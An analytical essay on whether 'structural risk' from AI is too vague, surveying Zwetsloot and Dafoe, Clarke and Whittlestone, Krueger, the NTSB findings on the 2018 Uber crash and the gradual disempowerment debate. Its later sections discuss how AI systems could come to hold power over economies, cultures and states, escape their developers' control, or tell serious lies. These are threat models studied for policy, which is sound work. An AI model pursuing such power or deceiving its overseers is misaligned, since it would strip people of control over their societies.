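# Is structural risk from AI too vague or unfalsifiable? The objections, the replies and the tests

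## What structural risk means and the four objections to it

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from incentives and social arrangements around the technology, even when no one involved is malicious or incompetent. Suppose two companies are racing to release similar products. Each may shorten its safety tests because it expects the other to do so, which increases the danger to the public although neither company wants that. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea to AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. Academics, government-backed reviewers and AI companies have since used it, sometimes under other names. The four lasting objections to the idea are that it is too broad to act on, that it includes ordinary social change, that no evidence could show it false, and that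 it excuses developers from responsibility.

### Misuse, accidents and what they leave out

In 2019 analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by faking a politician's voice or fitting a cheap drone with software that recognises targets. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. The distinction was useful because each group has its own remedies. People worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, whose discoveries can also be used as weapons, and discussed whether researchers should submit AI work for review before publishing it. People worried about accidents tried to make systems interpretable, so that engineers can partly understand what an algorithm is doing, and robust, so that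 the systems do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both groups useful but argued that together they still miss a great deal. Both focus on "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong. The remedies then address only that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, European railways helped cause the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. No one misused the railways, and the trains worked as designed. Historians still argue over how much the timetables mattered, but the example shows the kind of cause that an inquiry into culprits and malfunctions would miss.

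The disagreement is over what would have prevented a harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse asks whether stopping one malicious person would have prevented it, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents asks whether a more careful engineer would have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added what they called the structural perspective, which starts from the suspicion that changing any one person's conduct would have left the level of risk about the same. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

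### Pressure on AI, and pressure from AI

AI and its surroundings can affect each other, and existing pressures can make AI more dangerous. The clearest case in the 2019 article is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking, but engineers had turned that feature off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore looked to regulation and legal liability,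 which change what every company in a market can expect.

AI can also change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the missiles and submarines that would survive a surprise attack and could hit back. If AI lets one state collect and process enough data to track another's submarines and missiles, the second state can no longer count on its forces surviving. In a crisis, it then has a reason to escalate before it loses them, even if its aims are defensive. A war that began this way might involve no AI weapons, yet AI would have raised the risk of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is.

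### How the term spread

Other writers adopted and broadened the idea. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, drew on it to argue that AI systems already in use could make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, noted that people were using the term "structural risk" for somewhat different ideas. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, classed the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural and compared it to climate change. Some experts reason in a similar way without using the term. One of the 272 who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) revised their scores after deciding that quite severe harms stem from bad competition, which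 leads to cut corners on safety and pressure to deploy.

Kyle Kilian has made the most systematic attempt to sort the field. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a paper with a revised version in 2025, keeps both directions of cause and adds a class for loops between them:

- Antecedent structural causes are pressures that exist before the AI does any damage, such as a race that pushes a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly.
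- Antecedent AI system causes run from the technology outwards. Kilian's main example is social media, where many people hold recommendation algorithms partly responsible for political polarisation.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles that strengthen themselves. Companies hurry so as not to fall behind, governments invest more for reasons of national security, and the extra money sharpens the race among companies.

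Kilian concedes that classifying cases this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others.

Much of the literature prefers the term "systemic risk" for nearly the same thing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they discuss effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar scheme, with misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) in place of malfunctions. But the term also has other meanings. In finance, it usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, and the European Union's AI Act gives it a separate legal meaning, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises as underspecified. International bodies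 have also started using "structural". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a class called "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" for slow effects on jobs, education and independent judgement.

The best-known specific claim is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their work and judgement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The critique *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) finds the same hypothesis in work by Krook, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, and by Kasirzadeh.

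### The four objections

Writers who take structural risk seriously supply much of the material for the case against it. At full strength, the objections run as follows.

A category that covers nearly everything is too broad to act on. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) searched the literature for "structural risk", "systemic risk" and related terms, reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources. The categories include environmental damage, discrimination, warfare and harm to animals, and no single policy or agency could deal with them all. Practitioners have responded by setting such risks aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, puts structural risks outside the scope of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, because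 the category is much bigger than the others and each risk in it often needs its own approach. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a safety framework for India, likewise sets aside labour disruption, cognitive atrophy and digital addiction as "ill-defined, systemic", though it ranks them among the gravest threats from AI.

One objection is that every important technology rearranges society, and AI may be one more. Fossil fuels changed where people lived, what work they did and how states fought, and Kilian accepts that all general-purpose technologies have cascading indirect effects like these. On this view, "structural risk" is a new name for familiar upheaval, and it presents change that some people dislike as a hazard that someone ought to prevent. The evidence often cannot settle the matter. The World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research which found that employment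 among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. According to a footnote, the research cannot separate AI's effect from other influences, such as changes in hiring. Companies that have to choose which dangers to prepare for want firmer criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires among other things that a risk be "net new".

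A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation in advance, and claims of structural risk seldom do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which the economy grows and people stay well off while they lose influence over economic decisions, so that prosperity hides the loss. They also describe one in which people struggle to meet basic needs, so both good and bad news fit the hypothesis. If a government passes strict AI laws, a believer can reply that the companies wrote them, and if a decade passes without visible harm, that the process is slow. Reinterpreting a claim after the fact so that contrary evidence no longer counts is called an immunising move. If believers can make such moves without limit, their claim gives a minister or a regulator no reason to expect one future over another.

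One objection is that attributing a harm to incentives implies that nobody in particular caused it. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, made this point in a comment under Krueger's post. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, Shah observed, whereas "structural" sounds as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". A company facing a lawsuit could use that description to argue that its competitors left it no choice and that only governments acting together could have changed the outcome. The label may also lead developers to take responsibility for less. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks aside partly because they are much harder for a developer to address, and Aggarwal and colleagues count something as an AI safety risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it.

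### Why one answer does not serve for the others

The cases above show that a claim can answer three of the objections and still be open to the fourth. The Uber crash is a specific event, the pressures behind it came from a contest to build AI products, and the investigators could have found that the brake was on and had failed. But people can still dispute whether the engineers, their managers or the regulators should answer for it. A claim about youth employment in Korea is narrow, and anyone with the records can check whether the jobs disappeared, but their loss would not establish that AI was the cause. The nuclear scenario depends on a definite military capability, so it is neither vague nor a case of ordinary social change. But ten years without a nuclear war would not show that the risk had stayed level, because the risk can rise without a war occurring.

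Structural risk could likewise remain too broad even if the other objections were answered. If each of the 13 categories that Uuk and colleagues list had a measurement, a comparison with the past and a responsible body, the categories together would still be too varied for one programme of work.

The objections affect one another in practice. A vague claim is usually harder to test, and a court can do little with a harm that nobody has traced to AI. Progress on one objection makes the next easier to discuss but does not settle it.

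### Questions to put to a claim

Assessing a particular claim takes a series of questions, asked in order. The sequence below is a synthesis of the literature on structural and systemic risk, and no single source sets it out.

1. What does "structural" mean here? The speaker may be recommending a viewpoint from which to study any risk, naming a class of risks, or predicting one particular harm.
2. What is the mechanism, link by link, and what would stop it? Regulation, protest, market demand and bargaining can all slow or reverse a trend, and a claimant should be able to explain why they would fall short.
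3. What would have happened without AI? This is the baseline, and without one an observer cannot tell a harm of AI from a change that was coming anyway.
4. What observation would count against the claim? The claimant has to name it before the evidence arrives.
5. What can anyone measure now that tracks the harm? Economic growth would be a poor indicator of gradual disempowerment, for instance, because the hypothesis allows growth and loss of influence to go together.
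6. Who stays answerable? Even under heavy pressure some developers, users and officials had choices, and the claim should leave room to say what they owed to others.
7. What rule could someone enforce? A workable rule tells a named party what to do and gives an agency or a court a way to check.

The order of the questions matters because a baseline is hard to choose before the mechanism is clear, and an indicator proves little until the claimant has said which readings would count against the claim. If a claim fails an early question, the claimant may only need to restate it and start again from the first question.

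## Deciding whether "structural" names a viewpoint, a category or a specific threat

The force of the complaint that structural risk is too vague depends on whether "structural" names a viewpoint, a category or a specific threat. A viewpoint can be very broad because it does not sort anything. A category needs a boundary clear enough for people to tell which cases fall inside it. A specific threat does not need a boundary, because a prediction that competition will lead a certain kind of company to drop a certain safeguard is right or wrong whatever its label.

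The wording usually shows which use a speaker means. Someone who says "we should look at the incentives" is recommending a viewpoint, someone who says "most AI risk is structural" is assuming a category, and someone who says "rival laboratories will shorten their safety tests" is predicting a threat. Speakers go wrong when they defend the modest viewpoint and then draw conclusions about the size or priority of structural risk, which only a category could support.

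### Structure as a viewpoint

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone write that they had become confused about which risks counted as structural. Accidents and misuse often have structural causes too, such as incentives for developers to skimp on safety mechanisms. Clarke and Whittlestone concluded that "structural" primarily describes a perspective, a way of examining the incentives behind a risk.

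They reuse the avalanche comparison and add a reason for it. When many hikers could set off the snow, preventing a disaster person by person means stopping all of them, so it may work better to deal with the steepness of the trails. If a hypothetical 100 hikers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of starting an avalanche, the chance of at least one avalanche is about 63 per cent. Keeping one hiker at home leaves it at about 63 per cent, but moving the trail to a gentler slope that halves each hiker's chance lowers it to about 39 per cent. With only one hiker, keeping that person at home would remove the risk, so the structural perspective is most useful where many people could cause the harm.

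If "structural" names a viewpoint, anyone can analyse any risk structurally, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural or how much priority structural risk deserves. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a given risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Treating "structural" as a viewpoint answers the complaint about breadth. But if every risk can be viewed structurally, calling one risk structural does not distinguish it from the others. Anyone who defends the term this way has to give up claims about how much of the danger is structural. Critics can still ask whether the viewpoint helps identify causes or remedies that other approaches miss.

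### Structure as a category

Clarke and Whittlestone still thought it sometimes useful to discuss risks that arise mostly from structural factors. They described two groups of these risks, which follow the two directions of influence in the 2019 Lawfare article.

- AI risks with structural causes include dangerous trade-offs between safety and performance. They also include the spread of models that others can misuse, when researchers release them for the sake of reputation or to meet publication requirements. In a third example, companies and states hand control to AI systems bit by bit because they cannot otherwise stay competitive.
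- "Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI are harms whose immediate cause need not involve AI. Cheap misinformation may erode trust until societies struggle to coordinate in a crisis, and faster research may put dangerous biotechnology within reach of people who would use it. AI could also make surveillance more rewarding, or favour large firms until markets become monopolies.

Neither group is separate from accidents and misuse. Misinformation involves malice as well as incentives, whereas people can gradually hand over control, and monopolies can grow, without malice or incompetence. In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone allow that writers could define structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important, provided they say so and accept that the category has vague boundaries.

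Clarke went further in a later reply under the post, writing that when things go wrong, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a harm misuse if it is mostly malintent, an accident if it is mostly incompetence and structural if it is mostly incentives. But Clarke found it "pretty unclear what 'mostly' means" and thought the abstraction mostly unnecessary and confusing. This objection is serious because Clarke had helped to clarify the term and still thought that incentives matter.

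"Mostly" is hard to define because causes do not come in a common unit. If a tired engineer makes an error under a deadline, nobody can measure how many parts of the outcome were tiredness and how many were deadline. Other writers have tried to sort harms without weighing causes:

- A commenter under the post pointed to a scale in law that runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. It depends on what a person knew or should have known. It can therefore grade an engineer's conduct, but it leaves out why so many engineers face the same temptation.
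- *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, has three questions as its basis: whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately.
- *Risk Areas*, an online overview of dangers from advanced AI, contains a stricter definition. Structural risks are harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

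The definition in *Risk Areas* replaces "mostly" with a question about what would have happened otherwise. This question is easier to answer, though the answer can depend on whether one asks about a single event or the continuing risk, as the Uber crash shows.

### What "the large majority" could mean

In a post mainly about blame, Krueger claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. This seems to treat structural risk as a share of the total. But Krueger recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, and they hold that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural.

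If Krueger means the viewpoint, the claim is that incentives matter a great deal in most of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Krueger's evidence fits this claim, since even the stories told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, involve races between developers and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. But incentives affect almost everything people do, so finding them in a story does not show that they matter more than the technical difficulty of controlling AI.

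One could try to measure the importance of incentives by how much risk would disappear if they changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, that removing competitive pressure would cut it to 2 per cent, and that better safety engineering under the same pressure would cut it to 3 per cent. Competitive pressure then accounts for 80 per cent of the risk and poor engineering for 70 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some catastrophes require both causes, so removing either would prevent them. Krueger could therefore be right that most of the risk is structural while someone else is right that most of it is accidental. Neither share would show which remedy is cheaper or more feasible.

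If Krueger means a category, the claim needs a rule for deciding which scenarios belong to it. In the post, Krueger warns only that "structural" does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI", so a scenario in which an AI escapes its developers' control can still count. In the comments, Krueger called the distinction between accident and misuse almost never useful and urged people to be clearer about exactly what they are discussing, advice that also applies to "structural".

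The claim is strongest as a specific threat. Krueger expects that, without regulation, companies will deploy AI recklessly and without accounting for externalities, the harms that fall on other people. Krueger expects this because most people are, on this view, somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. A critic can dispute this by looking at how companies have handled other hazardous technologies and whether regulation changed their conduct. The phrase "large majority" is still a judgement, because Krueger offers no calculation to support it.

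### The 2018 Uber crash on all three readings

The crash that writers most often use to illustrate structural risk also shows how much depends on what "structural" means. The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The only person in the car, a test operator, was unhurt, although Clarke and Whittlestone describe the death as a passenger's. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement at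 each switch, so it did not predict her path correctly. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then held back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and after that it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about one second before impact.

Nine months before the NTSB's final report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the disabled emergency brake to pressure from competitors and from inside Uber. The NTSB recorded technical reasons. Uber delayed hard braking because of false alarms, and it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the car could not rank braking commands from two systems. The investigators did not attribute either choice to competition. Competition may still have played a part,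 since Uber solved the radar problem after the crash and might have solved it sooner if it had been in less of a hurry. But the evidence for pressure from rivals is weaker than the evidence for causes inside Uber.

One incentive does appear in the official account. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The company said that a new tablet had simplified the second person's task, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

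Treated as a viewpoint, "structural" leads to questions about why Uber removed safeguards and whether other companies would do the same. The NTSB's findings help answer them. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no corporate safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with an operator inside, and in November 2019 other developers could still test there as Uber had. The investigators recommended that federal regulators make safety self-assessments compulsory and that Arizona review applications before testing. Both measures would apply to every developer, regardless of who was operating the car in Tempe. The NTSB reached these recommendations without using the language of structural risk, which suggests that asking about incentives and rules matters more than the name.

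If "structural" names a category, whether the crash counts as a structural harm depends on the definition. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. It didn't weight these causes, so asking whether the crash was mostly due to incentives can't settle the matter. Clarke and Whittlestone put the crash among risks with structural causes but added that "accident risk" would also describe it well. Clarke later softened this to "can partly be described". Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, rejected the word "accident" because the crash was predictable and avoidable.

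Under the definition in *Risk Areas*, the crash was not structural, because one change would probably have prevented it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

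The answer changes if one asks about the continuing risk instead of the single crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with the level of risk when they introduced the structural perspective. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent checks of camera footage across all its test sites caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Replacing the operator in the Tempe crash would therefore have done little to make the programme safer. But switching Volvo's automatic braking back on across the fleet would have reduced the risk from Uber's cars considerably. The case for calling the risk structural is strongest for all the developers testing on public roads taken together, because a fix by one company would not have protected people from the other companies' cars.

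"Structural" could also name a specific threat, such as the prediction that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads will remove safeguards to test faster unless a regulator stops them, and that bystanders will die as a result. This is clear enough to check. Uber's removal of the second operator supports it, as does Arizona's lack of scrutiny. Pennsylvania's experience counts against the part about regulators. Testing permits there were voluntary, yet all six developers had obtained one, and by late 2019 all of them kept two people in each car. State officials said companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. Anyone defending the prediction would have to explain why reputation worked there, or narrow the prediction to places where companies gain nothing by appearing careful.

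### When vague edges matter

A defender of the category can reply that useful categories often have vague edges. People use the words "hill" and "mountain" although nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other. Accident and misuse are vague at the edges too. Some commenters on Krueger's post took "accident" to imply that no one could have foreseen the harm, while John Wentworth associated it with obvious risks that no one had dealt with. Steven Byrnes defended a rough distinction between catastrophes that an AI's builders wanted and those they did not, because newcomers often assume that all talk of AI catastrophe concerns villains. Rob Bensinger suggested that "accident risk" might be a better term than "recklessness" because it is vaguer, since researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that a warning about recklessness did not concern them.

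The reply works only if people agree on the clear cases. Everyone accepts that Everest is a mountain, but the Uber crash, a standard example of structural risk, doesn't meet one published definition of it. Tolerating borderline cases won't resolve a disagreement about which definition to use, so the speaker has to choose one first.

Once "structural" is defined, unclear boundaries do little harm when teaching, looking for causes or listing possible remedies. An investigator can ask what pressures Uber's engineers faced without deciding whether the crash was structural. The boundaries matter more for counting, ranking, funding and legislating.

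Counting is the simplest case. Suppose a researcher has ten harms, of which three are clearly structural, two clearly are not and five are mixed. The structural share could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, depending on how the researcher sorts the mixed cases. The claim that at least a quarter of the harms are structural holds however they are sorted, but the claim that the large majority are does not. Reporting the lowest and highest shares would show readers whether the mixed cases affect the conclusion.

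Ranking categories by seriousness is harder, because moving one case can change two totals. If researchers release a language model to win prestige and other people use it to spread misinformation, the harm fits both structural risk and misuse. Counting it under both inflates the sum, and moving it from one to the other may reverse the ranking. A tie-breaking rule makes the sorting consistent. Bensinger proposed one for accident and misuse, under which a disaster counts as an accident if a would-be dictator builds an AI and cannot control it, since the builder's wishes no longer affect the outcome. Someone comparing the totals should still check whether a different rule would reverse the ranking.

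A funder can often avoid deciding which projects count as structural by asking how much each would reduce a named risk and what it would cost. It can then compare a project on liability law directly with one on better brakes, whatever their labels. If the funder sets money aside for structural risk, it has to decide what counts, because applicants then have a reason to describe their work as structural.

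Legislators have the least room for vagueness because a company needs to know in advance whether a duty applies to it. They usually replace the broad idea with something an official can observe. An Arizona order signed on 1 March 2018 asked companies for a written safety statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber did not have to file one because its cars always carried an operator. Seventeen days later, one of those cars crashed in Tempe while its operator was watching a television show. After the crash, Pennsylvania's guidance for testers used speed, and a car travelling above 25 miles per hour needed either a second operator or one with enhanced training.

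## Stating the mechanism and what would stop it

A warning that people will slowly lose control of society to AI is hard to dispute until someone explains how it would happen. The explanation needs to include the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that ends in the harm, and the forces that might slow or reverse it. Critics can then accept some links in the chain and reject others. Gradual disempowerment is a good example because its proponents published a long chain of causes and critics have attacked almost every link.

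### How people would lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work and thought, so a company or government that neglects people harms itself. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. If AI takes over most of the work, the second influence disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and purchases to have less influence as well. This could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone.

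In the economy, companies adopt AI when it does a job better or more cheaply, and those that refuse lose business to those that adopt it. A smaller share of income then goes to wages. Most people's spending money comes from wages, so businesses have less reason to make what households want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that people will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those human-AI teams get more done but express people's values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while they still have jobs.

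Culture has had a safeguard against harmful ideas, because ideas that stopped people from being productive, or killed them, put the groups that held them at a disadvantage. AI systems can write, compose and keep people company without human producers, so ideas that harm people could spread without putting anyone at a disadvantage. AI-generated material might also exploit psychological weaknesses.

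Governments depend on citizens for tax revenue and staff, including soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies and uses AI for administration and security needs its citizens much less. Politicians might still sign laws while AI systems propose, draft and interpret them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens.

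One reply is that people could use one system to protect themselves from another, for example by electing a government that taxes AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, so losses in one system would weaken people's defences in the others. By the end, people could no longer control resources or shape events, and might be unable to feed themselves.

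Some of these links have better support than others:

- Kulveit and colleagues argue for the pressure to adopt AI from ordinary competition, and for the importance of tax revenue from the record of rentier states.
- They support the spread of losses from one system to another mainly by reasoning, with examples of how money buys political influence.
- They take as a premise that AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role.
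- They give little argument that the loss would reach the people who own and direct the AI, or that nobody could undo it later.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take the authority back. Evidence that a government relies heavily on AI therefore does not show that its citizens are permanently disempowered. Anyone who claims this also has to explain what would stop the citizens from reversing the arrangement.

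### Whether obedient AI would prevent it

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted the outcome in a comment under the paper's online announcement. He argued that if developers learn to make each AI system do what its designers intend, at little extra cost, people who own wealth could have capable AI representatives invest and bargain for them, and warn them if they were about to lose control. The representatives could copy whatever strategy an uncontrolled AI might use to gain influence, so people would keep roughly the share they started with. Greenblatt does worry that some people will use AI to seize power from others, but he considers that a separate problem with different remedies.

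One of the paper's authors called this a good objection and replied that personal AI representatives may not solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company's AI might warn it that a race to deploy new systems was dangerous, but also correctly tell it that stopping alone would hand the market to a rival. This author thinks the main question is how hard it would be for the parties to coordinate.

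Good advice also helps only those who ask for it and act on it, which Steven Byrnes called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have consulted the best economists about price controls, and Byrnes saw no reason to think that access to an AI would have changed Chávez's decision. Where safety depends on nearly everyone taking part, a few well-advised people cannot make up for the rest. A race between companies continues if half of them let their representatives negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse.

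Another participant in the discussion imagined two rival teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, A wins, and its people may no longer be in control. Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and thought that keeping people in charge might put B at only a one-time disadvantage.

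The two sides differ here over a quantity that someone could in principle estimate. Suppose two companies start out equal and grow at the same rate, except that one loses resources by keeping people in charge. If it loses 10 per cent of its resources once, it still holds about 47 per cent of the two companies' combined resources 20 years later. If it falls 10 per cent further behind every year, it holds about 11 per cent. The argument for disempowerment needs the loss to recur, and neither side has shown whether to expect a single loss or a recurring one.

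They also mean different things by an "aligned" AI. Kulveit, replying to another critic, said the argument still works if AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. It fails only if "aligned" means something more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. Kulveit and colleagues expect many AI systems to serve institutions instead of individuals. An AI that faithfully pursues a company's growth may do nothing for the company's workers and perhaps little for its chief executive.

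### Who would own the income

The other critic was Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, covers the economy, culture and the state in turn. He accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that some would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners, who are human. If they do, competition among easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever remained.

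If AI systems received 80 per cent of a country's income and people received 20 per cent, a 50 per cent tax on the AI income, paid out to citizens, would raise the human share to 60 per cent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for a kind of company that would make AI agents accountable, gives a similar answer. It argues that someone must receive the gains from automation, that taxes may discourage work by AI less than work by people, and that governments could direct the money to those who lose their jobs. It relies on people's power to vote and regulate as the protection against other kinds of disempowerment.

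Kulveit replied to Davidson that these answers rely more heavily on the state. Owners keep their property only while courts and police protect it, and citizens receive the tax money only while a government chooses to pay it. Davidson asked how that would differ from today, since property already depends on the state. A co-author answered that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. The co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in the leading private AI companies. Davidson's side replied that the restriction would limit AI investors at least as much, so it explains why some people would fall behind others but not why people would fall behind AI.

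Davidson's argument is strong against the claim that lost wages alone would disempower everyone. It is weaker when applied to people who own nothing, because their income would depend on the government. The appeal to voting in *How to Count AIs* has the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues claim that votes would lose influence once governments no longer needed workers, so a critic who replies that people can still vote has to show that voting would still influence governments.

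### Who would shape culture

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money decide what sells. People harmed by the material would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who chose well.

Kulveit objected that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what consumers want. Money does not reliably protect anyone from this influence. Kulveit gave the example of people in India and Pakistan with very little money who run anonymous accounts that influence American political debate, including the opinions of billionaires such as Elon Musk. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produce the culture. A co-author replied that people already fill the internet with clickbait because it pays, and that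 companies would compete to have their AI make more of it.

Another commenter doubted that volume would decide the matter. People can pay attention to only so much, so a small budget might buy material nearly as engaging as a large one. Groups that favour human control might then compete on almost equal terms even if they funded 1 per cent of the output and their opponents funded the rest. That depends on how quickly extra spending stops making material more persuasive, which researchers could study long before AI dominated the economy.

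### Whether everyone loses influence, or only most people

Davidson's most important objection is about who would lose power. If states stop needing citizens' work, he expects power to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power as well, unless the AI was misaligned. They would be few enough to negotiate, would have strong reasons to keep control, and could ask truthful AI systems what was about to happen. He guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered after the technical problem of alignment has been solved. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to think about those two dangers, not as an important risk of its own.

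Kulveit doubted that leaders control their institutions as firmly as Davidson supposes. In Britain, officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over the rates or the spending. A chief executive or president may likewise serve an organisation more than direct it. Another co-author thought leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Once some did, others would feel pressure to follow to keep up.

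A commenter pointed out that the comparison with kings is flawed because monarchs did not lose their powers quietly. The English executed Charles I and drove out James II, the French executed Louis XVI, and later British monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. Read this way, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others. The commenter allowed that persuasion also played a part, since kings and aristocrats read writers who argued for more popular government. But in all these cases power passed to other people, so we cannot conclude from this history that it would pass to machines.

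Davidson and Kulveit are partly defending different claims. One is that most people would lose influence to the few who own and direct AI. Davidson accepts this as a real danger and says it could happen through markets and competition, without anyone plotting to seize power. The other is that the owners and officials would lose influence too. That claim also requires an explanation of why people who can see the danger, and have the most to lose, would not act. Evidence for the first claim is therefore not enough to support the second.

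Calling gradual disempowerment a lens does not refute either claim. It makes the idea a viewpoint in Clarke and Whittlestone's sense, but the route through markets and competition that Davidson accepts is a specific threat.

### A story in which every step is plausible

Another commenter under the announcement asked the authors for a simple story, a caricature if necessary, in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems whose goals no person endorsed. The commenter had tried to write one and got stuck. How would shareholders lose their money? What would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building more machines? The commenter thought the story unlikely while three conditions held:

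- Developers can prevent AI systems from telling serious lies.
- AI systems do not get strong property rights before people have good reason to trust them.
- There is no global war that seems worth fighting to the point of destruction.

If any of them failed, especially the one about lying, the commenter agreed that recovery would be hard.

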